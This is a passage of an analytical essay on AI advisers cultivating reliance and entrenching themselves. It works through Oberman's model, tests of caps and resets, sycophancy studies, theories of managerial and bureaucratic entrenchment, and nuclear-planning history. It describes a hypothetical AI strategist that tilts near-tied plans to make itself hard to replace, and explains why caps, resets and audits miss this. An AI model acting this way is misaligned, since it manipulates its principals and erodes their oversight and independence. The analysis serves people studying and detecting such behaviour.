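Oberman analyses two safeguards that the conversation itself can't alter. One is a fixed cap on reliance. With a cap of 0.2, the person doing the hard task would never lose more than 0.2 of their guarantee per round. The bound is much weaker in richer settings, because a single bad decision can spoil everything after it. The loss can then be as large as the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, while the maximum possible loss is 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 400 times the cap and the maximum possible loss is 20. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the cap is below 5 percent, and a state that followed its strategist so rarely would get little use from it. The adviser also still has an incentive to cultivate reliance, and will do so until reliance reaches the cap.

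The other safeguard is a reset that periodically returns reliance to zero, before the adviser has gained enough from it to make up for the loss from cultivating it. In the worked example, sending a cultivating message in the first of 15 rounds loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it only 0.097 over the remaining 14. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, so cultivation becomes worthwhile for the adviser. If rounds were weeks, a reset every quarter would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance, but one every four months would not.

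The safe interval depends heavily on the model's parameter values, as the table shows for an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95. The first row uses Oberman's values, and the other rows vary them.

| Change to the example | Patience threshold | Reliance at which cultivation stops | Longest session in which it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0.1, *h* = 0.01) | 0.909 | 0.47 | 15 rounds |
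| Messages build reliance twice as fast (*h* = 0.02) | 0.833 | 0.74 | 6 rounds |
| Cultivating costs a fifth as much (*c* = 0.02) | 0.667 | 0.89 | 3 rounds |
| Cultivating costs nothing (*c* = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 round |
| Reliance adds no approval (*a* = 0) | 1 | Never starts | Any length |

The third row roughly matches the air-defence case, in which the role-enlarging plan stops two fewer raids in a hundred than the better plan. The fourth row may match it more closely, because the leaders never see how the better plan would have done and so have no reason to rate the strategist lower. When plans are nearly tied, the strategist loses little by cultivating reliance, and a reset would then have to come every few weeks or more often.

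Another problem with resets is that reliance is a habit of people. Wiping the strategist's memory, which is how Oberman describes a reset, wouldn't make the officers start checking its plans again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomised trial in which some participants talked to a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations, and others to one that couldn't. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. The trial didn't test periodic wipes, and its participants weren't officers, but it suggests that people's attachment doesn't depend much on what the machine remembers. If the leaders came out of each reset still following 60 percent of the advice, 15 more weeks of cultivation could take them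 to 65 percent.

Neither safeguard reverses what the advice has already done. Oberman imagines a world with a good state and a bad one, and nobody can leave the bad one. If a cap holds reliance at 5 percent and the adviser pushes for the bad state every week, the chance of still being in the good state after a year is about 7 percent. If a ministry had disbanded its human crews on the strategist's advice, a cap or reset wouldn't bring them back or restore unaided skill that had decayed in the meantime. Oberman therefore argues for installing both safeguards at deployment, but admits that the people who enforce an institutional cap may also rely on the system.

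### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

If an adviser benefits from cultivating reliance only when its patience exceeds a threshold, developers could try to build a strategist that optimizes only for the current round. Experiments from six years before Oberman's paper suggest that this is harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes its audience. Oberman calls this a direct ancestor of the reliance model, in which the adviser's messages change the person who will judge its next message.

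One of their tests had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next, the same kind of trade-off as in cultivation. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which should have made the agent defect every time, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. But agents often cooperated when an outer training loop kept copying the best performers. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method, produced agents that cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five. This is apparently because an agent that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it receives the reward for that earlier choice and credits it to the current one.

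A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a strategist will act short-sightedly, although these were tiny agents in an artificial game, and a language model might behave differently. Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy much like Oberman's reset, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own investment. This brought cooperation down to near its normal level in most versions of the simple tests, but it didn't work well in their news-recommender simulation. A reset might also work poorly in settings more complicated than Oberman's.

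### Does approval rise with reliance?

Oberman assumes that reliance adds to approval, and without this assumption the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance. The evidence from ordinary users is mixed. Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and friendly, and others were cold and formal. People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks went on, yet they grew sadder about the conversations ending and said they wanted more AI companionship in future. Across all the versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in 114 people followed for over a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative feelings about it faded.

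If leaders reacted like this, a strategist trained on their ratings would have little reason to cultivate their reliance. But a minister who has grown tired of the strategist may still renew its contract because next week's defence plan depends on it. If developers train or select strategists on renewals or usage, the incentive to cultivate reliance remains even when leaders want the strategist without liking it.

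The other doubtful assumption is that cultivation reduces approval at all, and the evidence suggests that Oberman's model may be too optimistic here. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic AI, one that tends to affirm whatever the user thinks, more and rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most people preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. After three weeks of using one, they were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. If flattery both earns approval and builds reliance, *c* is negative, and even an adviser that cares only about the present has a reason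 to cultivate reliance.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that the penalty for cultivating reliance is closer to zero. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions, but less often than average when they had acted on the AI's words in ways they seemed to regret. The researchers also tested a standard preference model, which developers use during training to score answers by how much people would like them. Choosing answers by its scores did not much change the share that were disempowering. Training on approval might then leave a system roughly indifferent between answering and cultivating reliance, so even a small benefit from reliance could lead it to cultivate.

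All of these studies concern people chatting about their own lives or about politics. A defence minister has a staff to criticise the advice and, eventually, battlefield results to compare it with. These checks would probably penalise obvious flattery, but they would do much less to penalise a preference among plans that are almost equally good.

### Leaders who read the advice and think

The people in Oberman's model either comply with advice or ignore it, but real planners can also learn from it. A general staff might learn from the strategist's plan where the enemy's launchers are and use this to write a better plan of its own. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) allows for some of this by giving each user three options: solving the task alone, accepting the AI's answer, or using the answer but checking it. Users then revise their trust based on the outcomes.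 Oberman shows that people who can learn from the advice keep at least as strong a guarantee as people who can't, so the model overstates their loss. Users who learn from outcomes would also lose trust in an adviser whose cultivating messages were noticeably worse, though this would do little when the plans were nearly tied.

Advice can also put people off, which Oberman's model doesn't allow for. *When not to help* (Steyvers, 2025) models users who stop paying attention to an assistant that interrupts too often, and some of whom switch it off. An assistant that plans for a long relationship therefore holds back when its help would add little. In this model patience leads to restraint, which is the opposite of Oberman's result and rather encouraging. Still, the assistant holds back partly to protect its own future use, and a strategist that kept quiet for this reason might also choose when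 to speak for the same reason.

The model assumes that good answers build no reliance, and this is probably the assumption that matters most for the strategist. In the air-defence case, the leaders rely on the strategist because its plans work. Suppose that each good answer builds reliance half as fast as a cultivating message would, with everything else as in the worked example. Cultivating then adds less, so the patience threshold rises to 0.957 and a strategist with a discount factor of 0.95 never cultivates. But the leaders' reliance still passes 0.47, after about two and a half years instead of 15 months, and it keeps rising because the strategist never stops giving answers that build it.

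## Economic and bureaucratic theories of entrenchment and lock-in

The adviser in Oberman's model influences only the habits of the person it advises. An AI strategist's plans also determine what a state buys, builds and trains for, so they can make the strategist harder to replace even if nobody's trust in it changes. Economists have studied this problem in company managers since the 1980s, and sociologists described something similar in civil servants much earlier. Managers and civil servants have salaries and careers, which an AI strategist lacks, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies to it.

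### A manager who makes himself expensive to replace

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) consider a manager who can invest shareholders' money in assets that any competent successor could run, or in assets that are worth more under him. For example, a chief executive with a background in railways could pay out spare cash as dividends or spend it on upgrading the railway. The upgrade makes the shareholders more dependent on the railway, and so on him, which gives him a reason to choose it even when they would be better off with the dividend. A secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow similarly becomes harder to replace.

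An investment entrenches a manager only if the owners can't get their money back afterwards. A specialised plant that he runs unusually well entrenches him if the firm could sell it only at a large loss. Hiring extra workers doesn't, because his successor can fire them.

In the model, the manager's ability is α, and his best available successor has a lower ability, α<sub>s</sub>. An investment of size *I* costs *p* per unit and earns αB(*I*) under him, where B rises with *I* but more and more slowly. Before he is paid, the firm is worth αB(*I*) − p*I*. That value is highest when one more unit of investment earns exactly what it costs:

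$$\alpha\,B'(I^*) = p$$

Here B′(*I*) is what the last unit invested earns, per unit of ability. The manager owns a fraction θ of the shares, so he cares about the firm's value to that extent. But he also negotiates his pay, and he does this after the money is gone. At that point the board only asks how much more the firm would earn under him than under the successor, which is (α − α<sub>s</sub>)B(*I*). Call this the gap. He gets a share f′ of every extra unit of it, and his own favourite investment satisfies

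$$\theta\left[\alpha B'(I) - p\right] + (1-\theta)\,f'\,(\alpha-\alpha_s)\,B'(I) = 0$$

At the level of investment that is best for the firm, the term in square brackets is zero but the other term is still positive, so he invests more than that.

Suppose that B(*I*) = 2√*I*, each unit of investment costs 1, the manager's ability is 1.2 and the successor's is 1.0. The best investment for the firm is 1.44, which makes the firm worth 1.44 and the gap 0.48. If the manager puts half his weight on the firm's value (θ = 0.5) and gets half of any increase in the gap (f′ = 0.5), he invests 1.69. The firm's value falls 0.7 percent to 1.43, and the gap grows 8.3 percent to 0.52.

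A weight of 0.5 is high, since it means the executive owns half the company. Shleifer and Vishny assume a weight far below 1 because many top executives own very little of the firms they run. The table shows how the outcome of the same example changes as the weight falls.

| Manager's weight on the firm's value | Investment | Firm's value | Gap over the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
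| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 4.41 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the owners would have done better to hire the less able successor at the start, since the firm could have been worth 1.00 under him. But now that the money is spent, firing the manager would lose them 0.84, so they keep him. In practice, a board or a hostile bidder would probably step in before things got that bad.

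### Small losses and larger gains

The row for a weight of 0.5 is the one that resembles near-tied plans. In this example, the firm's value is 1.44 minus the square of the distance that √*I* has moved from 1.2, while the gap grows in proportion to that distance. A move of 0.1 lowers the firm's value by 0.01 and adds 4 times as much, 0.04, to the gap. A move of 0.01 lowers the value by 0.0001 and adds 40 times as much, 0.004, to the gap.

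The same reasoning applies to smooth functions other than square roots. Results are almost flat around the best plan, so a small departure from it barely worsens them. The adviser's advantage over a successor usually peaks at a different plan, so the same departure can make the adviser noticeably harder to replace.

An adviser that makes many small choices benefits most. Moving ten separate investments like the one in the example by 0.01 each adds 0.04 to the gap in total, as much as moving one investment by 0.1. But the owners lose only 0.001 in total, instead of 0.01. A chief executive might make one big acquisition in a year, whereas an AI strategist could settle thousands of details, such as which feeds to connect and which crews to retrain.

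In the tenure calculation, a strategist had to put more than 5 percent of its weight on its own tenure before it would recommend plan C (the strategist allocates the interceptors) over plan A (human staff run the defence). C was a fixed package, two points worse than A. If the strategist can choose how far to go, there is no threshold, and any weight on its tenure moves it slightly past the best plan. But with a weight of 1 percent, each step would be tiny, and it would take a great many to matter.

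Sometimes a state's options don't vary smoothly. A state either signs an alliance or doesn't, and one plan may be far better than any other. A bias toward advice that deepens dependence would then lead to a much worse plan or wouldn't arise at all.

The board in the model fails to stop the manager because it knows less than he does about what the investments are worth. Shleifer and Vishny point out that even several years later, it is very hard to tell whether a manager overpaid by 10 percent for a company with a long-lived and growing income. An error of 0.7 percent would be hopeless to find. But they note that a board may easily see that the firm has come to depend on the manager, even while it is unsure whether the investment was a mistake. A state could presumably also see that it has come to depend on a strategist, even while it is unsure whether the strategist's advice was mistaken.

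Even for human managers, there is only indirect evidence of the deliberate entrenchment in the model. Companies that bid for other companies often lose market value when they announce the bid, which is consistent with managers overpaying for job security. Head offices often give their divisions fixed capital budgets and demand returns above the cost of capital, which would be odd if division managers proposed only good projects. However, Shleifer and Vishny concede that it would be extremely difficult to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers choose projects because they enjoy them and not to protect their jobs.

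### An adviser without a salary

Although a strategist has no pay to negotiate and owns no shares in the state, managers also gain job security and more freedom to choose what the company does from entrenchment, and Shleifer and Vishny deliberately leave open what managers ultimately want. The argument requires an adviser that steers other people's resources into commitments they can't easily undo, and that benefits from being hard to replace. A strategist that recommends how a ministry spends its budget fits this description if a wider gap keeps it in its post or makes leaders readier to accept its next plan, and if that serves its goal. If neither effect serves its goal, f′ is zero and it stops at 1.44.

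The company that sells the strategist, however, does earn something like a salary. It renegotiates the price after the ministry has paid to connect its radars and retrain its officers, just as the manager negotiates after spending the money. If the versions of the product that encourage deep integration are renewed at higher prices, the company will tend to keep those versions, and this selection would entrench the product without anyone at the company planning it.

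A superhuman strategist would have a stronger incentive than the manager, because the distortion grows with the difference in ability. If the strategist's ability is 2.0, the human staff's is 1.0, and the other numbers are unchanged, investment rises from 4 to 6.25. The state loses about 6 percent of the possible value (3.75 instead of 4), and the gap between the strategist and the human staff rises from 4 to 5. The leaders would have little reason to complain, because the human staff could have achieved at most 1.00.

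If another vendor offers an equally able system, there is no difference in ability and therefore no incentive. But *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2004) shows that a manager can be entrenched even when his successor is just as good. In its model, a manager picks a long-term strategy, and the firm's results over two periods depend on that strategy and on the effort of whoever is in charge. After a bad first period, the incumbent still has his reputation at stake, while a newcomer can blame the strategy he inherited. The head of the telecoms company Marconi did this when he told an interviewer that he wasn't on the board when it made the key strategic decisions. The firm therefore has to pay a newcomer more to get the same effort, so keeping the incumbent may be cheaper.

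The difficulty of assigning blame carries over to software, though the part about pay and effort doesn't obviously do so. If one strategist has redesigned a city's air defence and a rival system takes over, a bad month could be the fault of the rival or of the old design. The state would find the rival harder to judge than the original was, which gives it a reason to keep the original regardless of which is more capable.

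The model also implies that a manager who is weak at the firm's existing business has a reason to move the firm into something he is good at, which may matter more than plan C. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a marketing specialist whose company now needs a cost-cutter, and who buys a firm with well-known brands so that his company needs marketing again. By the same logic, a strategist that was superb at allocating missiles and mediocre at negotiation might steer a state toward contests that missiles decide. Experts on air defence would not notice the steering, because each air-defence plan could be excellent.

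### Officials who know more than their masters

Managers in these models benefit from being hard to replace, but the sociologist Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, describes a dependence that would arise even if officials did not want it. Officials train for years, specialise and know the files, unlike the ruler they serve. If they stop working, chaos follows, and replacements are hard to improvise. The ruler is therefore a dilettante facing an expert, whether that ruler is a king, a parliament or the voting public.

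Weber thought that an absolute monarch was often in a worse position than a constitutional one because he had no public criticism to compare with what his officials told him. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees about abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them. A state keeps its war plans secret for good reasons, so a head of government who takes advice from an AI strategist would be closer to the absolute monarch's position.

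Weber argued that officials also deliberately increase their advantage by keeping more secret than their work requires. An AI strategist wouldn't need secrecy to gain such an advantage, because if it compares ten thousand options before ranking three, leaders can't follow the comparison even if it hides nothing.

Weber also warned against treating indispensability as power. Slaves were indispensable to the economies that relied on them, yet they had no say. A state could likewise depend heavily on an AI strategist without the strategist gaining any power. Weber also observed that an occupying army can keep a country's officials at work by replacing only the people at the top. Similarly, the main beneficiary of a state's dependence might be whoever controls the strategist, whether that is the vendor or a foreign service that gains control of the vendor.

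Economists in 1968 mostly assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, as The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013) recounts. The economist William Niskanen, in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, instead assumed that officials wanted bigger budgets, though not job security. In the model he went on to develop, the bureau knows what its services cost and the legislature doesn't. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the bureau looks for the largest output whose cost is still just below what the legislature thinks it is worth, then exaggerates the cost of any smaller output.

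Suppose a ministry values three missile batteries at 24 and six at 31, and each battery costs 5 to run. Three batteries leave a surplus of 9, and six leave 1. A bureau that wants the largest budget asks for six and claims that three would cost 24. If the ministry believes this, six looks like the better purchase, because three would leave no surplus.

Miller and Moe trace the result to the bureau's effective monopoly on information about costs. The strategist in the air-defence case has a similar monopoly, since it supplies the estimates for the plans that would not use it. But the bureau's tactic is much cruder than a tilt, because it wastes most of the surplus and an auditor who priced three batteries independently would expose it. The theory may not describe real bureaus very well. Niskanen revised it in 1975, and adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians* lists later work that set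 out to show that the US Congress does control its bureaucracy. If Congress does have that control, the legislature's ignorance is partly a choice, and a state could also choose to know more about its strategist.

### Learning, switching costs and lock-in

Lock-in can also happen when nobody has either a motive or an informational advantage. The economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, so that an early lead, even an accidental one, can decide which technology wins. Imagine two planning systems, one that plans alone and one that works alongside human planners. In its first year the solo system would score 60, and every year of service adds 2 points. The joint system would score 58, and every year of service adds 4. (All of these numbers are made up.)

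A ministry that picks the better system each year picks the solo one, 60 to 58. The next year it compares 62 with 58, and it never switches. After ten years its system scores 80, while the joint system would have reached 98 had the ministry chosen it at the start. Each annual decision was correct on that year's figures. Switching at that point would mean an immediate drop of 22 points and eleven years before the joint system caught up, which a state with enemies would find hard to accept.

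The economist Paul Klemperer analysed markets in which changing supplier is expensive and sellers offer bargains to win customers whom they can charge more later. A very cheap first contract for an AI strategist would fit that pattern, but an efficient vendor could also offer one, so a ministry can't infer much from the price alone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), following the political scientist Paul Pierson, notes that lock-in in politics and administration often has less to do with technical merit than with sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. The paper's example is railway gauges. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with an Act in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War sped up the spread of a single gauge in place of more than twenty incompatible ones. The American case also suggests that lock-in can be undone, because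 railways built to the other gauges eventually changed.

### Rivalry between states

Competition with a rival may keep a state from slowing down, even if it notices that it is becoming too dependent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a cycle in which AI-run operations set the pace and people then need more AI to keep up. Removing AI from the military would endanger the state, because a force without it would be outmatched. They expect people to lose command through a series of small decisions rather than a coup. Each decision is sensible because it saves time or money, but together they leave people without the skills to take back command.

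*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions across the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that this need weakens as AI takes over the work. Politicians might still officially make the decisions while increasingly asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Competition is enough to drive this process, without any scheme by the AI systems, because those who hold back from using AI lose out to those who don't.

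Kulveit and colleagues write that people stop investing in human skills once they *expect* a machine to take over. A ministry might therefore stop training planners years before any AI strategist could replace them. They also write that rulers may prefer AI systems to human officials because the systems, if successfully controlled, don't take bribes or build up independent power. This might strongly appeal to a ruler tired of the officials Weber described, but the ruler would still have less expertise than the adviser.

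Rivalry also complicates the definition of self-entrenching advice. Suppose that in the air-defence case, where plan A was slightly better than plan C, the enemy now lets its own AI plan the raids. The raids arrive so fast that human crews stop only 60 percent of them, while the strategist stops 75 percent. Plan C is now better, so recommending it is no longer self-entrenching. The enemy's leaders may be in the same position. Both sides would be safer at the old pace, with their own staffs in charge, but neither can return to it alone, and an audit of either strategist would find nothing wrong with its advice.

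Both papers offer arguments but no measurements of a state going through this process. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance, such as the Luddites breaking machines and Hollywood's writers striking over AI. He adds that the people whom AI displaces now are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. His objection seems right about societies in general but is less convincing about a general staff, whose officers can't strike and whose work the public never sees. Senior officers do have other ways to defend their jobs, though.

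### The case for depending on a better tool

All of these theories can make ordinary specialisation look sinister. Shleifer and Vishny themselves think most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though they also entrench him. In the example, replacing the manager before he has invested anything would lose the owners 0.44, because the firm could be worth 1.44 under him and only 1.00 under his successor. The best possible investment raises that loss to 0.48, so owners who want the 1.44 have to accept the extra dependence.

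Avoiding dependence on the manager can be a worse mistake than tolerating the tilt. If the owners allowed only the 1.00 of investment that would suit the successor, the firm would be worth 1.40 under the manager. That is a loss of 0.04, four times what they lose when a manager with a weight of 0.5 gets his way. With a weight of 0.25, however, the manager's overinvestment loses them 0.09, so caution is the better choice. A ministry that buys only what its human staff could run might therefore be protecting itself or wasting its strategist, depending on how strong the tilt is.

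Older research, which Shleifer and Vishny contrast with their own, found reasons to expect too *little* specialised investment. Someone who pays for an asset that is useful only with one partner can later be exploited by that partner, and so invests less. A ministry pays for its own data links and training, so fear of being exploited by the vendor could easily lead it to integrate less than it should.

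Dependence is not harmful in itself. Weber argued that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to older kinds of administration. Modern states can't function without trained officials, but hardly anyone would return to government by part-time notables to end that dependence.

The most awkward objection is that, by the arithmetic of the hill, a tilt lowers results by only 0.7 percent, so perhaps the state should worry about something else. Even the added dependence seems to do little harm. If the manager is unavailable 5 percent of the time, the extra 0.04 of gap lowers results by 0.002 on average, which is less than the 0.01 that the owners have already lost.

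I think this objection succeeds against any single tilted decision.

It is weaker against thousands of them, because the gaps add up. In the air-defence case, two years of plan C left the city 13 points worse off without its strategist. The 5 percent is also misleading for a state at war, because an enemy who knows that a city can't defend itself without one system will try to disable that system on the night of the largest raid.

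Even when a specialised investment is as good as any other, the manager can also use the wider gap between themselves and a replacement to claim a larger share of the profits, a cost that doesn't show up in the firm's results. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a board may therefore sometimes be right to refuse an investment that would have made the firm more valuable. A state could reasonably turn down a slightly better plan for the same reason, if the plan would let a vendor dictate its price.

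### Telling efficient dependence from entrenching dependence

In the example, the loss from replacing the manager rises from 0.44 to 0.48 because the investment is worth making, and from 0.48 to 0.52 because he wants to be hard to replace. Only the second increase matches the definition of self-entrenching advice. An observer can't separate the two increases from the total alone, but may be able to use the model to decide where to look for evidence of each.

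One way to tell entrenchment from efficient specialisation is to look at the return on the last unit of investment. When the manager invests 1.69, the average return is about 1.85 for every 1 spent, but the last unit returns only 0.92. Efficient specialisation would stop when the last unit just covered its cost. A review of an AI strategist should therefore examine what the most recent extension added, because a review of whether the whole system has been worth the money would miss the problem.

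Another sign of entrenchment is how the strategist responds to competition. The best level of investment doesn't depend on the successor's ability, but the level an entrenching manager chooses does. If a better successor turns up, with an ability of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the entrenching manager cuts his investment from 1.69 to about 1.56, while an honest one stays at 1.44. So it is suspicious if a strategist recommends less integration for itself when a stronger rival comes on the market and nothing else has changed. This sign isn't conclusive, because an honest strategist that expected the state to switch soon would also advise against spending money on links that only the current strategist could use.

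Entrenchment can also show in a choice between designs that would work equally well. Shleifer and Vishny expect managers to prefer informal understandings to written contracts, because a written contract stays with the firm when the manager leaves. Their example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. A strategist could record its reasons for each battery's firing rules in a form that the human crews and a rival system can read, or keep them in its own memory. If the written record would have almost no drawbacks and the strategist keeps recommending against it, better air defence can't explain that advice.

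## Military staffs and consultants as precedents

If advisers gain from being hard to replace, human advisers should show signs of trying to become so. Military staffs and management consultants are fairly close parallels to an AI strategist. Staffs draw up war plans that political leaders have to approve, and consultants sell public bodies advice they are free to ignore. Critics have long accused both of giving advice that expands their own role. The evidence varies a lot in quality, and factors other than self-interest could explain much of what happened in each case.

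### General staffs and the offensive

One theory holds that general staffs prefer to attack partly because attacking serves their interests as organisations. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* applied organisation theory to France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, and the political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera made related arguments about the years before 1914. An offensive usually takes a larger army than a defence, which justifies a larger budget. It also follows a detailed timetable that politicians find hard to question, which gives the staff more autonomy. And because the attacker chooses where the fighting starts, the staff can plan the opening of the war without waiting to see what the enemy does.

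The German General Staff before 1914 is the standard example. Its plan, usually named after its former chief Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. The staff also had a plan for sending the main force east, but stopped updating it in 1913. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, told him this was impossible, because the existing deployment had taken a year to prepare and nobody could improvise another. The British offer was a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead.

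The Kaiser had the formal power to decide, but he had only one current plan to choose from. A few officers could presumably have kept the eastern plan up to date with little effect on the western one, so the staff's advice had an entrenching effect.

There is much less evidence that the staff aimed at this. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia mobilised more slowly, so attacking France first made sense even to someone who didn't care how large or independent the staff was. Moltke's uncle, who ran the same staff in the 1880s, had planned to stay on the defensive in the west. The staff presumably wanted resources and autonomy as much then as it did later, so that alone can't explain why the plan changed. Not all the soldiers wanted a bigger army, either. The Prussian War Ministry resisted much of the expansion the staff asked for.

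Kier, in *Imagining war*, disputes the claim that armies inherently prefer the offensive. She argues that an army's culture shapes how it responds to constraints that civilians set, such as the terms of conscription. When France cut conscription to one year in the 1920s, its officers believed that soldiers with so little training couldn't carry out an attack, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Officers with different beliefs might have responded to the same law by asking for a small professional army that could attack. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that France and Britain lost in 1940 because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because the doctrines were wrong. This objection concerns why they lost, so France is still an example of an army that chose to defend.

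If Kier is right, what an AI strategist learned in training might matter more than any interest all strategists share, much as the French army's beliefs mattered.

German staff officers also stood to gain commands and promotions from a larger army, which weakens the comparison with an AI strategist. Their wish to control events is a closer parallel. If developers score a strategist partly on how accurately it forecasts results, it will score higher with plans whose course it controls. This incentive is much like that of Krueger and colleagues' news recommender.

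### How a list of targets became a demand for weapons

In the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), the historian David Rosenberg calls the first integrated US plan for nuclear war "an American Schlieffen Plan". Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, dominated the planning that led to it. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) gave the first detailed account of how this happened. According to Burr's summary in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004), intelligence officers kept finding more targets, the Air Force asked for more weapons to hit them, and neither the other services nor President Eisenhower managed to stop this. Readers can follow the process step by step in declassified documents and Rosenberg's later paper.

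Civilians gave up control of nuclear planning early. In 1948 the National Security Council intended to settle when and how the United States would use nuclear weapons, but instead it endorsed a paper, originally from the Air Force, that argued against limiting the military's options. Only the president could order a nuclear attack, but the military could plan one however it thought best. The leaders in the air-defence case have a similar arrangement with their strategist.

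The number of targets then multiplied. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave top priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. By 1955 planners had identified about 960 airfields as possible targets, which greatly raised their estimates of the number of weapons needed. Strategic Air Command could argue for both the targets and the weapons. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956), prepared for the Joint Chiefs, covers the selection and justification of targets, the damage required and the weapons to be used.

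The number of weapons also depended on how certain the planners wanted to be of destroying each target. Suppose each weapon destroys its target with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of weapons needed to destroy the target with probability *P* is then

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

U.S. war planners wanted a 90 percent chance of severely damaging a target. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that raising this standard to 99 percent would double the number of weapons needed, while lowering it to 70 percent would cut the number roughly in half. If three weapons leave a one in ten chance that the target survives, six leave a one in a hundred chance. A leader who heard only that the planners wanted to be "90 percent sure" would have had little idea that a lower standard would take so many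 fewer weapons.

The planners then added margins of their own. The Joint Chiefs required at least a 75 percent chance that the weapons for each target would arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, the average in the finished plan was 85 percent, which raised the number of weapons further. If each weapon has a 75 percent chance of arriving, one meets the minimum, but the 95 percent that planners eventually wanted for 215 targets would take three per target.

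They also counted only blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation, and they counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage. By their method, destroying a city like Nagasaki required three 80-kiloton weapons. The United States had destroyed Nagasaki with one 22-kiloton weapon, about an eleventh of that total yield.

The Joint Chiefs sent the resulting requirements through a liaison committee to the agency that built the bombs. The stockpile grew from 12,305 weapons in 1959 to more than 23,000 in 1961. The larger stockpile didn't satisfy the requirements, partly because the planners used whatever weapons they had. George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, complained that the plan reflected the forces available rather than a precise set of objectives. Better intelligence also kept adding targets. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of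 China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes the same process in the 1960s, when newly discovered Soviet nuclear sites increased the Pentagon's demand for warheads.

The documents support each link between targets and weapons, but they don't support blaming SAC alone. The Joint Chiefs added the new category of targets in 1950 and approved the damage standards in 1960. SAC had more influence over how this guidance was carried out. The Joint Chiefs ranked the categories of targets, but SAC planned to strike all of them at once, so the ranking had very little effect. SAC had an honest reason for this, since a mass attack would overwhelm Soviet air defences and more of its crews would get home.

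### Why civilians found the plan hard to contest

By the late 1950s several commands had nuclear weapons, and their plans often covered the same targets. The Air Force first wanted to solve this by putting the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines under a single strategic command. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls advising his superiors to drop this proposal because it would provoke the other services. He suggested they instead seek a single war plan and a joint staff located with the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha. They agreed, and Eisenhower approved the joint staff in August 1960. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, became the staff's director.

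One argument for Omaha was that SAC had the computers. Two months after the decision, the Navy checked and found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work. SAC had won the job partly because it seemed indispensable, and nobody had checked whether it was before the decision was made.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, spent two hours trying to talk Eisenhower out of the arrangement. He argued that the Joint Chiefs would find it very hard to review target lists and plans that another body had drawn up. This was a good prediction. Defense Secretary Gates and the Joint Chiefs went to Omaha for briefings on 1 December, and the Chiefs approved the plan about a week later. At full strength, the plan assigned 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points, about three for each.

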